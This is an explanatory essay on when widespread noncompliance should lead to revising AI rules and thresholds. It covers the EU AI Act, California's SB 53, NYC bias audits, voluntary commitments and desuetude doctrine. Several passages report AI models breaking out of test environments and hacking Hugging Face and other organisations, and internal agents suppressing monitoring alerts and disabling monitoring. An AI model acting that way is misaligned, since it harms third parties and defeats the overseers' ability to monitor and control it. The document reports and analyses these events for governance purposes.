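# Whether widespread noncompliance should lead to revising an AI rule or its thresholds

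## AI rules, compute thresholds and how they are enforced

When many of the people covered by an AI rule don't comply with it, lawmakers can enforce the rule, relax it, redesign it or leave it in place unenforced. The right choice depends on the reasons for the noncompliance, which can differ even between cases that look similar.

New York City requires employers who screen job applicants with automated tools to publish a bias audit of those tools, and many employers publish nothing. In December 2023, EU negotiators agreed on a compute threshold to identify the most powerful AI models. Only a handful of models had reached it then, and developers have since taken dozens past it. Both cases can prompt calls to revise the rule as out of touch with practice, but only failing to publish a required audit breaks the law. Passing the EU threshold gives a developer extra duties, which it may then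 perform or neglect. The number of models above the threshold therefore does not measure noncompliance, though it may well show that the threshold now covers more models than its drafters had in mind.

Noncompliance here means that those bound by a rule fail to do what it requires. The question is what widespread noncompliance shows about a rule, and when it gives lawmakers a reason to change the rule rather than just enforce it.

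Whether widespread noncompliance should lead to revising an AI rule depends partly on who wrote the rule and who can change it. A legislature must normally pass a new statute to amend an existing one, but it can let an agency change a statute's numerical thresholds. AI companies also write rules for themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out the safeguards needed for different AI capabilities. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A company can revise its own framework at any time unless a law attaches conditions, as a California law now does.

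### Training compute, triggers and limits

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Training compute is the total, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (The similar-looking FLOPS, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip.) For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. By this formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Doubling the parameters raises the total to 1.8 × 10^25. A chip that performed 4 × 10^14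 useful operations a second would need nearly 800 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, while ten thousand such chips would need about a month.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. The best-known one is in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law regulating AI. *Article 51* of the Act creates a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", defined by their "high impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers thus use compute as a proxy for what a model can do. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a model in the class by decision, whatever its compute, and can change the threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new full legislative procedure.

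The AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold is a trigger. Companies may lawfully cross it, but they take on extra duties when they do, just as a person whose income passes a certain level must file a tax return. Crossing a limit, such as a speed limit, is illegal. The Act also has limits, though they are not numerical. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, since December 2026, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. A company breaches the Act as soon as it offers a prohibited system, whereas a company that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP breaches it only if it then neglects the extra duties, for instance by never notifying the Commission.

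Public debate often confuses levels that trigger obligations with limits that developers must not exceed, partly because people call both "thresholds". A report that thirty models have "exceeded the EU threshold" sounds like a report of thirty violations, even though there may have been none.

### What the main rules demand

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin far below 10^25 FLOP. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's criteria are that a model was trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, can generate language, or images or video from text, and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. These criteria are only indicative, so a smaller model may qualify if it is general enough, and a larger one built for a single job, such as weather modelling, probably does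 not.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. Providers must keep technical documentation to show the authorities on request, give usable information to businesses that build products on the model, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

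A provider must notify the European Commission if its model meets the 10^25 threshold. The Commission's *Article 52* summary gives the provider two weeks from when the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will, so the two weeks can begin before training ends. The provider may argue at the same time that its model does not belong in the class. If the classification holds, the provider must assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

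Most of the large developers try to show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that X signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta refused to sign. Meta's refusal is not noncompliance, because Article 53 lets a provider prove by other adequate means that it meets its obligations. A low signing rate would therefore be a poor measure of how many companies obey the law.

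California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, these companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what they do to reduce that risk, and how they guard the model's parameters against theft. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or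 to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

All frontier developers, not just large ones, must publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

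SB 53 is unusual in that a company can break the law by breaking its own promises. The state prescribes the topics that a company's framework must cover, but the company decides what to commit to. It can also lawfully weaken those commitments if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. One company may therefore violate the law while another that behaves identically does not, because the first promised more.

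New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. As in California, it requires large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, but it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident rather than California's 15 days. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers cannot have violated it yet.

### Who enforces them, and with what

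Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems that year but kept the duties for general-purpose models on schedule. The Commission acts through its AI Office. The Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where the dialogues do not suffice.

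*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's formal powers as a sequence. The Office can first demand documents and information. If these are inadequate, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model directly through an API or the source code. It can then require the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or in the extreme case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before that last stage, the provider may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding and accept as resolving the matter.

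Companies can be fined at each stage. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers that acted intentionally or negligently. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. Article 101 sets the same maximum for ignoring information requests or refusing access as for breaching the substantive duties, though Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for ignoring requests or refusing access.

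The American penalties are much smaller. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. A large frontier developer has by definition more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for a single violation is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones. Penalties of this size can hardly deter the largest developers by themselves, so any deterrent effect must come largely from publicity, repeated violations and the prospect of a court case.

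The EU's difficulty in enforcing its AI rules is a shortage of staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico, gives 37, and a September New York Times article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* gives about 40. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, describes 38 people as an addition to the AI Office, but the similar figure suggests this may be the same unit. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the entire Office employs around 145 people and quotes a researcher's estimate that supervising the most powerful models would take more than 150. EU salaries compete poorly with those in the AI industry, and the unit had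 no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025.

So far the Office has used only its mildest enforcement power, the request for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which draws on experience representing providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not taken part in the informal dialogues.

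That figure is the closest thing yet to a sign of widespread noncompliance with the Act's rules for general-purpose models, but it is inconclusive. The Act as adopted in 2024 gives providers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, so some of the missing summaries may not be due yet. There is also no published count of the companies that did comply, so 30 could be most of the field or a small part of it.

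The other early test concerns what the rules cover. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. By October the EU was investigating both companies, but there was doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The doubt arises because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to Uuk's summary of the New York Times article. If that exemption applies here, the law has a gap that stricter enforcement would not close.

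In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response. By early December 2026, no fine against a provider of a general-purpose model and no formal finding of infringement had become public. Four months is a short time for a regulator that must hear a company before fining it, and Christoph notes that the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, produced no fines in their first year either. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said that enforcement falls short of what he would like. An open letter from three civil-society groups, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), urges the EU to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. The letter also points to a weakness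 that more fines would not fix: the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and the EU still lacks the capacity to check those declarations, including the figures for training compute.

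## What counts as noncompliance and how it is measured

A company fails to comply with a rule when the rule is in force, the rule applies to the company, the duty has come due, and the company has not fulfilled it. Observers often check only the last condition because anyone can see that a document is missing from a website, whereas checking the others takes legal work and sometimes inside knowledge. An AI developer that has published no summary of its training content may therefore look noncompliant before the summary is due. Crossing a threshold, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP, only makes the rule apply to the company.

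Lawful avoidance means staying just outside a rule's scope. A developer that ends its largest training run at 9 × 10^25 operations, just under SB 53's threshold, does not need a safety framework under that law. Nor does a developer whose group earned $490 million the year before, though Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that the group may include major investors. Avoidance can defeat a rule's purpose as thoroughly as violation does, but regulators cannot fine anyone for it, so stopping it requires changing the rule's scope.

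A company that signs up to a voluntary scheme and then does nothing has broken a promise, even if there is no legal penalty, but a company that declines to join, as Meta did with the EU's code of practice, has not.

Disputes over what a rule means are harder to classify. Both sides may agree on what the company did but disagree about what the rule required. Until a court or regulator decides, an outsider can record only an alleged violation. Vague drafting produces many such disputes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of a proposed American framework, notes that the proposal ties testing duties and liability to "severe risk" without defining the term. It adds that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still hadn't settled the definition of incidents that companies must report.

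De facto drift is a growing gap between a rule's unchanged text and the behavior of those it is meant to govern. Because drift is a trend, detecting it takes at least two measurements made in the same way. Drift can occur without anyone breaking the rule, for example if employers respond to a rule on automated hiring by gradually rearranging their process so that a person signs off on every rejection. Conversely, a rule that nearly everybody ignored from the first day has not drifted, because practice never matched it.

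### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. Although OpenAI had published most of the relevant facts itself, it is still hard to say whether the company broke the law.

GPT-5.3-Codex is an OpenAI model that writes and runs computer programs. According to its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, which means that a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests and completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

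OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires, among other safeguards for High cyber capability, protections against misalignment before large-scale internal use. These guard against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work, rather than against malicious users. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so breaking this commitment would also violate state law.

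OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. In a note in the system card, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. It promised to clarify the framework's intended meaning in future versions.

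The text favours the Midas Project's reading. The column that lists safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. OpenAI relies on the phrase "in conjunction with", which appears in the neighbouring column on why the capability is dangerous. That column explains that a model that could both act alone for long periods and slip past OpenAI's controls might undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. This can be read as a limit on the safeguard, but it reads more naturally as the reason for having it. A separate table gives OpenAI some support, since it calls for a misalignment report when a model with long-range autonomy reaches High capability in any category. That entry might look redundant under the stricter reading, in which High cyber capability is enough by itself, but it also covers biology and AI self-improvement, for which the main table lists no misalignment safeguards.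 The stricter reading also predates the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, described cyber as the only category that triggered misalignment safeguards.

The two sides disagree much less about what OpenAI did. The company monitored internal use of the model after the fact, and wrote in the system card that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. If the requirement applied, OpenAI came close to conceding that it had not met it.

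OpenAI's reading also leaves open the factual question of whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company said it had no robust test for this and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and the system card itself describes the cyber results as suggesting improved autonomy over long tasks. The weakest part of OpenAI's defence is that it treated its two uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed High cyber capability because it could not rule it out, but assumed no long-range autonomy because it had not seen enough evidence of it.

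Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release, as SB 53 allowed. Honest confusion may still matter legally, because legislators exempted false or misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. But that exemption concerns what a company states about its compliance, and the Midas Project's main complaint was about what OpenAI failed to do.

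It is also unclear whether SB 53 made the Preparedness Framework binding. Since May 2026, OpenAI's official framework under the California law has been a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It describes its second cyber tier in much the same words as the old High level, but promises only "appropriate" mitigations and no specific misalignment safeguard for that tier. Because vaguer promises are harder to break, if recorded violations of SB 53 fall in the coming years, part of the fall could come from looser drafting rather than changes in how companies behave.

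No authority has publicly settled the matter. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December 2026 no finding or penalty under SB 53 had become public. California sued OpenAI in November, but the suit concerns the July attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that it was brought under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law. A careful tally would therefore list the GPT-5.3-Codex case as an unresolved allegation. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. If the new version adds the autonomy condition, OpenAI will have changed the text to match its practice.

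The Hugging Face attack produced a different kind of dispute, mainly about how capable a model was. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that one of the models involved had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Better tests would help more in such a case than better drafting.

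### New York's missing bias audits

A violation rate is a fraction:

violation rate = bound parties that failed to comply ÷ all bound parties

Both numbers can be wrong, as New York City's Local Law 144 shows. Since 5 July 2023, the law has required employers to obtain independent bias audits of the automated tools they use in hiring, post the results on their websites and tell candidates about the tools (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*). The central figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men to the next round, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 requires employers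 to disclose a low ratio but not to act on it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found bias audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and the required notices from 13 (3.3%). SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, reported the audit figure and concluded that employers were largely ignoring the law.

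The researchers called their result "null compliance" because they could not tell from a missing audit whether an employer had broken the law. Under the city's rules, a tool falls within the law only if the employer relies solely on its score or ranking, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets this test and does not have to publish the answer. An employer with no audit on its website may therefore use no such software, treat the software's ranking as a minor factor, or be breaking the law.

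The search results are consistent with violation rates from 0% to 95%, depending on how many of the 391 employers the law covered. If it covered n employers, including all 18 that posted audits, the violation rate was (n − 18) ÷ n. That is 95% if the law covered all 391, 82% if it covered 100, 55% if it covered 40, and 0% if it covered only the 18.

Some employers are probably wrong to consider themselves exempt. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring algorithms, told SHRM that vendors and employers claim exemption because a human makes the final decision, but that many tools reject applicants at an early stage. If no person weighs those rejections, the employer is relying on the tool's output and the exemption does not hold. But this is difficult to prove from outside. Guru Sethupathy, whose company FairNow conducts bias audits, said it is very hard to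 dispute that a human is involved somewhere.

The audits that employers did post may also be a skewed sample. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. Amanda Blair, an employment lawyer, told SHRM that disclosure invites scrutiny and that some employers preferred to wait and see how the city would enforce the law. An employer can also count as compliant with a weak audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law lets employers leave some historical data out of an audit if they disclose the choice, and that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

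Complaints are an even worse measure. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had received none when SHRM asked, roughly seven months after enforcement began. Schellmann's explanation was that most applicants do not know that software has screened them. An employer that hides its tool violates the duty to notify and also keeps applicants from learning that they have grounds to complain.

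The New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) checked the department's figures. Between July 2023 and June 2025, the department received two complaints about hiring tools. It reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of noncompliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential noncompliance. They also made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and operators sent three quarters of the calls about hiring tools to the wrong place. The department's low count was therefore due in large part to how it had looked for violations. The auditors wrote of "potential" noncompliance because, like the students, they could not always tell from outside whether the law covered an employer's tool. Their figure also can't be extrapolated to the whole city unless the department picked the 32 companies at random.

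### Scoring companies against their White House promises

For voluntary commitments, the denominator of a noncompliance rate is at least known, because the signatories are public. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased model weights (a model's learned parameters) from theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how fully the companies had kept them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

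The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the exact wording of the commitments. A company scored one on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the researchers found no sufficient document. They scored 16 companies, making 480 judgements in total, based on material available by the end of 2024. They used a language model to help with the search but reviewed the sources themselves, and they excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

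The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple lowest with 13%, equivalent to four indicators. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A company with excellent security may have good reasons to keep the details secret, but it would then score the same as a company with no security. The 17% is therefore a poor measure of how well companies guard their models, though it is a fair measure of what they disclose. A score can also be too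 high, since the researchers relied on each company's own account of what it did and could not inspect its practice.

Some zeros may reflect duties that hardly applied. The commitments of the first seven signatories covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and Wang and colleagues note that it was strange to ask companies that mostly do not develop models to secure model weights. The first signatories also had about 17 months to comply before the study's cut-off date, whereas Apple had five. Early signatories tended to score higher, but they were also the leading developers, with more staff and longer publication records, so the effect of time is hard to isolate.

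The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI might have tested its models and published the results without any commitment to the White House. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they did about each promise, for instance six months after making it. If someone could verify them, these reports would help outsiders distinguish new measures from what companies were already doing.

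### What a usable figure needs

To calculate a noncompliance rate, regulators need to know how many companies a rule covers, and they can find out by making companies declare whether it covers them. New York could require every employer above a certain size to state whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims an exemption, on what ground. A false statement would be a violation that an inspector could prove. Such declarations would also help outsiders interpret the European Commission's requests to more than 30 AI companies about missing training summaries.

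Employers can lie in declarations, so a regulator also needs to inspect employers that nobody has complained about. The simplest method is random inspection, and the sample need not be large. If New York had randomly chosen 50 of the 373 employers for which the students found no audit, and inspections had found ten using covered tools, that would suggest about 75 violators among the 373. Adding the 18 employers that posted audits gives 93 covered employers and a violation rate of about 80%. The margin of error is wide, but the rate would probably lie between 70% and 87%, a far narrower range than the 0 to 95% that the website search allows.

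Inspecting AI developers is harder because much of what matters happens inside the company. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the true extent of OpenAI's legal violations is unknown because the company has not been open about them. OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive and points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack. Yet even a candid developer may lack a full record. In October OpenAI reported that AI agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. An inspector who relied on the company's logs could miss the incidents in which safeguards had failed, so part of the count would have to come from protected whistleblowers and from outside evaluators with access to internal systems.

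Severity should be measured separately. Wang and colleagues gave one point for a programme to detect insider threats and one point for supporting education about AI. Equal points are reasonable for a scorecard but would mislead a lawmaker who cared mainly about theft of dangerous models. Bonta described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 known incidents, but that total is of little use to a legislator who doesn't know how many of the others resembled it. A regulator could publish the number of violations at each level of actual or potential harm, along with the number of companies bound by the duty. A drop in late notices would then not hide a rise in concealed break-ins.

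## The legal status of a rule that is widely ignored

In most legal systems, a rule keeps its legal force however many people break it, and an authority that has never enforced it may start at any time. The main exception is desuetude, the doctrine that a law can lose its force through long disuse and open violation. Few courts accept it, and those that do set conditions that no current AI rule comes close to meeting. More often, long practice has smaller effects, and can influence how courts read an unclear rule or treat past breaches.

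### Where desuetude holds

The doctrine comes from Roman law. The jurist Julian wrote that a statute could lapse through disuse "with the tacit consent of all" as well as through a legislator's vote. Johnson (2022), in *Dealing with Dead Crimes*, traces this to the Roman view that custom could make law just as legislation could, and so could also end it. A statute lapsed only when people had disregarded it so widely and for so long that a contrary custom had formed. A lack of prosecutions was not enough, since it could mean only that nobody had broken the law or that the emperor had spared a few deserving offenders.

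Legal systems that grew out of Roman law later split on desuetude, the doctrine that a law can lapse through long disuse. The German Historical School of the nineteenth century accepted it because its members thought that statutes and customs both expressed a people's legal consciousness, and Norwegian law has recognised it too. French, Spanish, Dutch and Italian law rejected it. Scots law accepts it for Acts of the Scottish Parliament passed before the 1707 union with England. A Scottish judge explained in 1931 that even these Acts lapse only when neglect is accompanied by a contrary practice so settled that it amounts to a repeal.

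Some early English judges declined to apply statutes that had long gone unused, but modern English courts unanimously reject this doctrine. Johnson links the rejection to the influence of John Austin, the nineteenth-century legal philosopher who defined law as command. Under that definition, a statute remains law even when people disobey it.

### The American rule

Some American courts at first endorsed desuetude, the doctrine that a statute can lapse through disuse. In 1840 the Iowa Supreme Court considered a criminal ban on settling public land that settlers had openly ignored for three decades. Enforcing it could have sent many of them to prison, and the court refused to revive it without notice. Courts in South Carolina and Pennsylvania took similar positions. Within a few decades, however, these courts reversed themselves and held that disuse gives courts no power to nullify a statute.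 *Desuetude, Due Process, and the Scarlet Letter Revisited* (Chivers, 1992) calls this the "American Rule." Johnson describes one harsh result, in which Philadelphia fireworks sellers were punished under a 163-year-old statute that a legal digest had listed as obsolete.

*District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953) shows why the American rule has defenders. A restaurant company in Washington had refused to serve Black customers. Acts of 1872 and 1873 made this a crime, but officials had not enforced them for more than 75 years and had licensed restaurants without regard to them. One appeals judge thought the Acts had lapsed, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that the executive's failure to enforce a law does not modify or repeal it, because repealing laws is as much a legislative function as enacting them. The Court accepted that reviving a forgotten criminal law could be hard on innocent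 people, but treated this as a reason to enforce the law leniently, not as a reason to find it invalid. If disuse had repealed the Acts, restaurants that discriminated and officials who let them do so would have abolished a civil-rights law that no legislature had voted to end.

Eight years later, in *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court seemed to take disuse more seriously. Connecticut had banned the use of contraceptives in 1879. A married couple, a woman for whom another pregnancy would be extremely dangerous, and their doctor asked the courts to declare the ban unconstitutional. In more than 75 years the state had brought one known prosecution, a test case that it then dropped, while drugstores sold contraceptives openly. Four justices called the laws "harmless, empty shadows" and concluded that the threat of prosecution was not real enough to justify a constitutional ruling,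 and the Court dismissed the case.

*Poe* left the ban in force. Johnson reconciles the two decisions by pointing out that *Poe* concerned when a court will hear a constitutional challenge, while *Thompson* concerned whether disuse repeals a federal statute. Together, the decisions mean that people bound by a dormant rule may be unable to challenge it because nobody enforces it, and cannot rely on its long disuse if somebody does.

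A dissent in *Poe v. Ullman* argued that the ban was not a dead letter, because Connecticut had re-enacted it twice since 1940 as part of general revisions of its laws. The dissent soon proved right. A birth-control clinic opened in New Haven on 1 November 1961, less than five months after the decision, and on 10 November police arrested its director and its medical director, the doctor from *Poe*. Their appeal, *Griswold v. Connecticut*, led the U.S. Supreme Court to hold in 1965 that the ban violated a right to marital privacy.

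Laws that courts have blocked can return in a similar way. Karsteter notes in a 2025 article on "zombie laws" that a ruling against a statute stops its enforcement but leaves its text in the code. Nearly half the states still had old abortion bans on their books when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, and officials could enforce some of them at once.

### West Virginia's exception

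According to Johnson, West Virginia is the only American jurisdiction that recognises desuetude as a valid defence. The leading case, the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia's *Committee on Legal Ethics of the West Virginia State Bar v. Printz* (1992), began after the manager of an oil company embezzled $395,515. The owner's son, lawyer Charles Printz Jr., gave him a choice between a strict repayment plan and criminal prosecution. The state bar's ethics committee wanted to reprimand Printz for threatening criminal charges to gain an advantage in a civil matter. Printz also appeared to have violated a 1923 state law that made it a crime to take money for not prosecuting an offence.

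The court dismissed the charges. It held that a penal statute may become void through desuetude if it meets three conditions:

1. The statute forbids only acts that are wrong because the law prohibits them (*malum prohibitum*), and no acts that are wrong in themselves (*malum in se*).
2. People have violated it openly, notoriously and pervasively for a long period.
3. The authorities have followed a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.

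The conditions are meant to establish whether a defendant had fair notice that the state might prosecute. The court said that a ban on axe murders would survive any length of disuse, because everyone knows that murder is wrong. For the second condition, it drew on Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the founder of the German Historical School, who required the acts that form a custom to be uniform and uninterrupted. The 1923 law met all three conditions. Its last reported prosecution was in 1938, and the court found no successful prosecution for this kind of offence anywhere in the United States in the previous 20 years.

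The ruling voided the law only where it stopped victims from seeking the return of what they had lost. A victim who demands an extra $20,000 for keeping quiet still commits extortion. The court added that the legislature could revive any lapsed statute by passing it again. Johnson reports that in July 2022 a West Virginia trial court blocked an abortion ban more than 150 years old, partly on the ground of desuetude. The legislature passed a new ban that September.

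### Bickel's argument and the separation of powers

Alexander Bickel, a constitutional scholar at Yale, argued in the early 1960s that courts should use desuetude, the doctrine that a law can lapse through long disuse, to make legislatures reconsider old laws. Repealing a law takes political effort, and few people organize against a law that nobody enforces, so it can stay in force long after most people stop supporting it. When a prosecutor revives such a law against one person, the executive is in effect legislating. A court that rejects the prosecution on grounds of desuetude returns the question to the legislature, which can ban the conduct again.

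Bickel also based the doctrine on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment by the law. Courts already refuse to apply criminal statutes so vague that they give people no fair warning and let officials choose whom to punish. Bickel thought a statute that had long gone unenforced caused the same two harms, even if its wording was clear. After decades of open violation, people reasonably conclude that the conduct is permitted, and an official who dislikes one of the violators can single that person out. Johnson gives the example of an Idaho prosecutor who charged eight pregnant high-school girls and their boyfriends with fornication in the 1990s. Most of the girls had applied for public assistance before they were charged. Martin Luther King Jr. was the first person Alabama ever charged under its income-tax perjury statute.

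Opponents reply that judges should not decide which laws are out of date. A Maryland judge wrote in 1829 that the power to declare a statute obsolete is the same as the power to enact a new one. Basing desuetude on due process partly answers this objection, since courts already refuse to apply statutes that violate the constitution. But few judges have adopted the constitutional version. Johnson notes that judges wary of new rights distrust it, while judges open to them have tended to rely on broader rights, as in *Griswold*.

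Desuetude, the doctrine that long non-enforcement can void a statute, also gives the executive a way to end laws by not enforcing them. Price (2014), in *Enforcement Discretion and Executive Duty*, argues that unless Congress authorises it, American officials may not license forbidden conduct in advance or exempt whole categories of offenders as a matter of policy. Under desuetude, officials who exceeded these limits for long enough would have repealed the statute.

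This objection is especially strong for AI rules. Bickel's democratic argument treats disuse as a sign that the public no longer supports a law, but a regulator may also fail to enforce a law because it has too few staff or because the companies it regulates are rich and persistent. A doctrine that cannot distinguish these causes would reward companies for outlasting their regulator.

### Kelsen and Hart on effectiveness

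The legal philosophers Hans Kelsen and H. L. A. Hart agreed that a legal system exists only if it is broadly effective. When a revolution replaces a government and its courts, the old constitution stops being law even if nobody formally repeals it. They also agreed that a single rule can remain valid while many people break it. They disagreed about whether a rule remains valid once it has become permanently ineffective.

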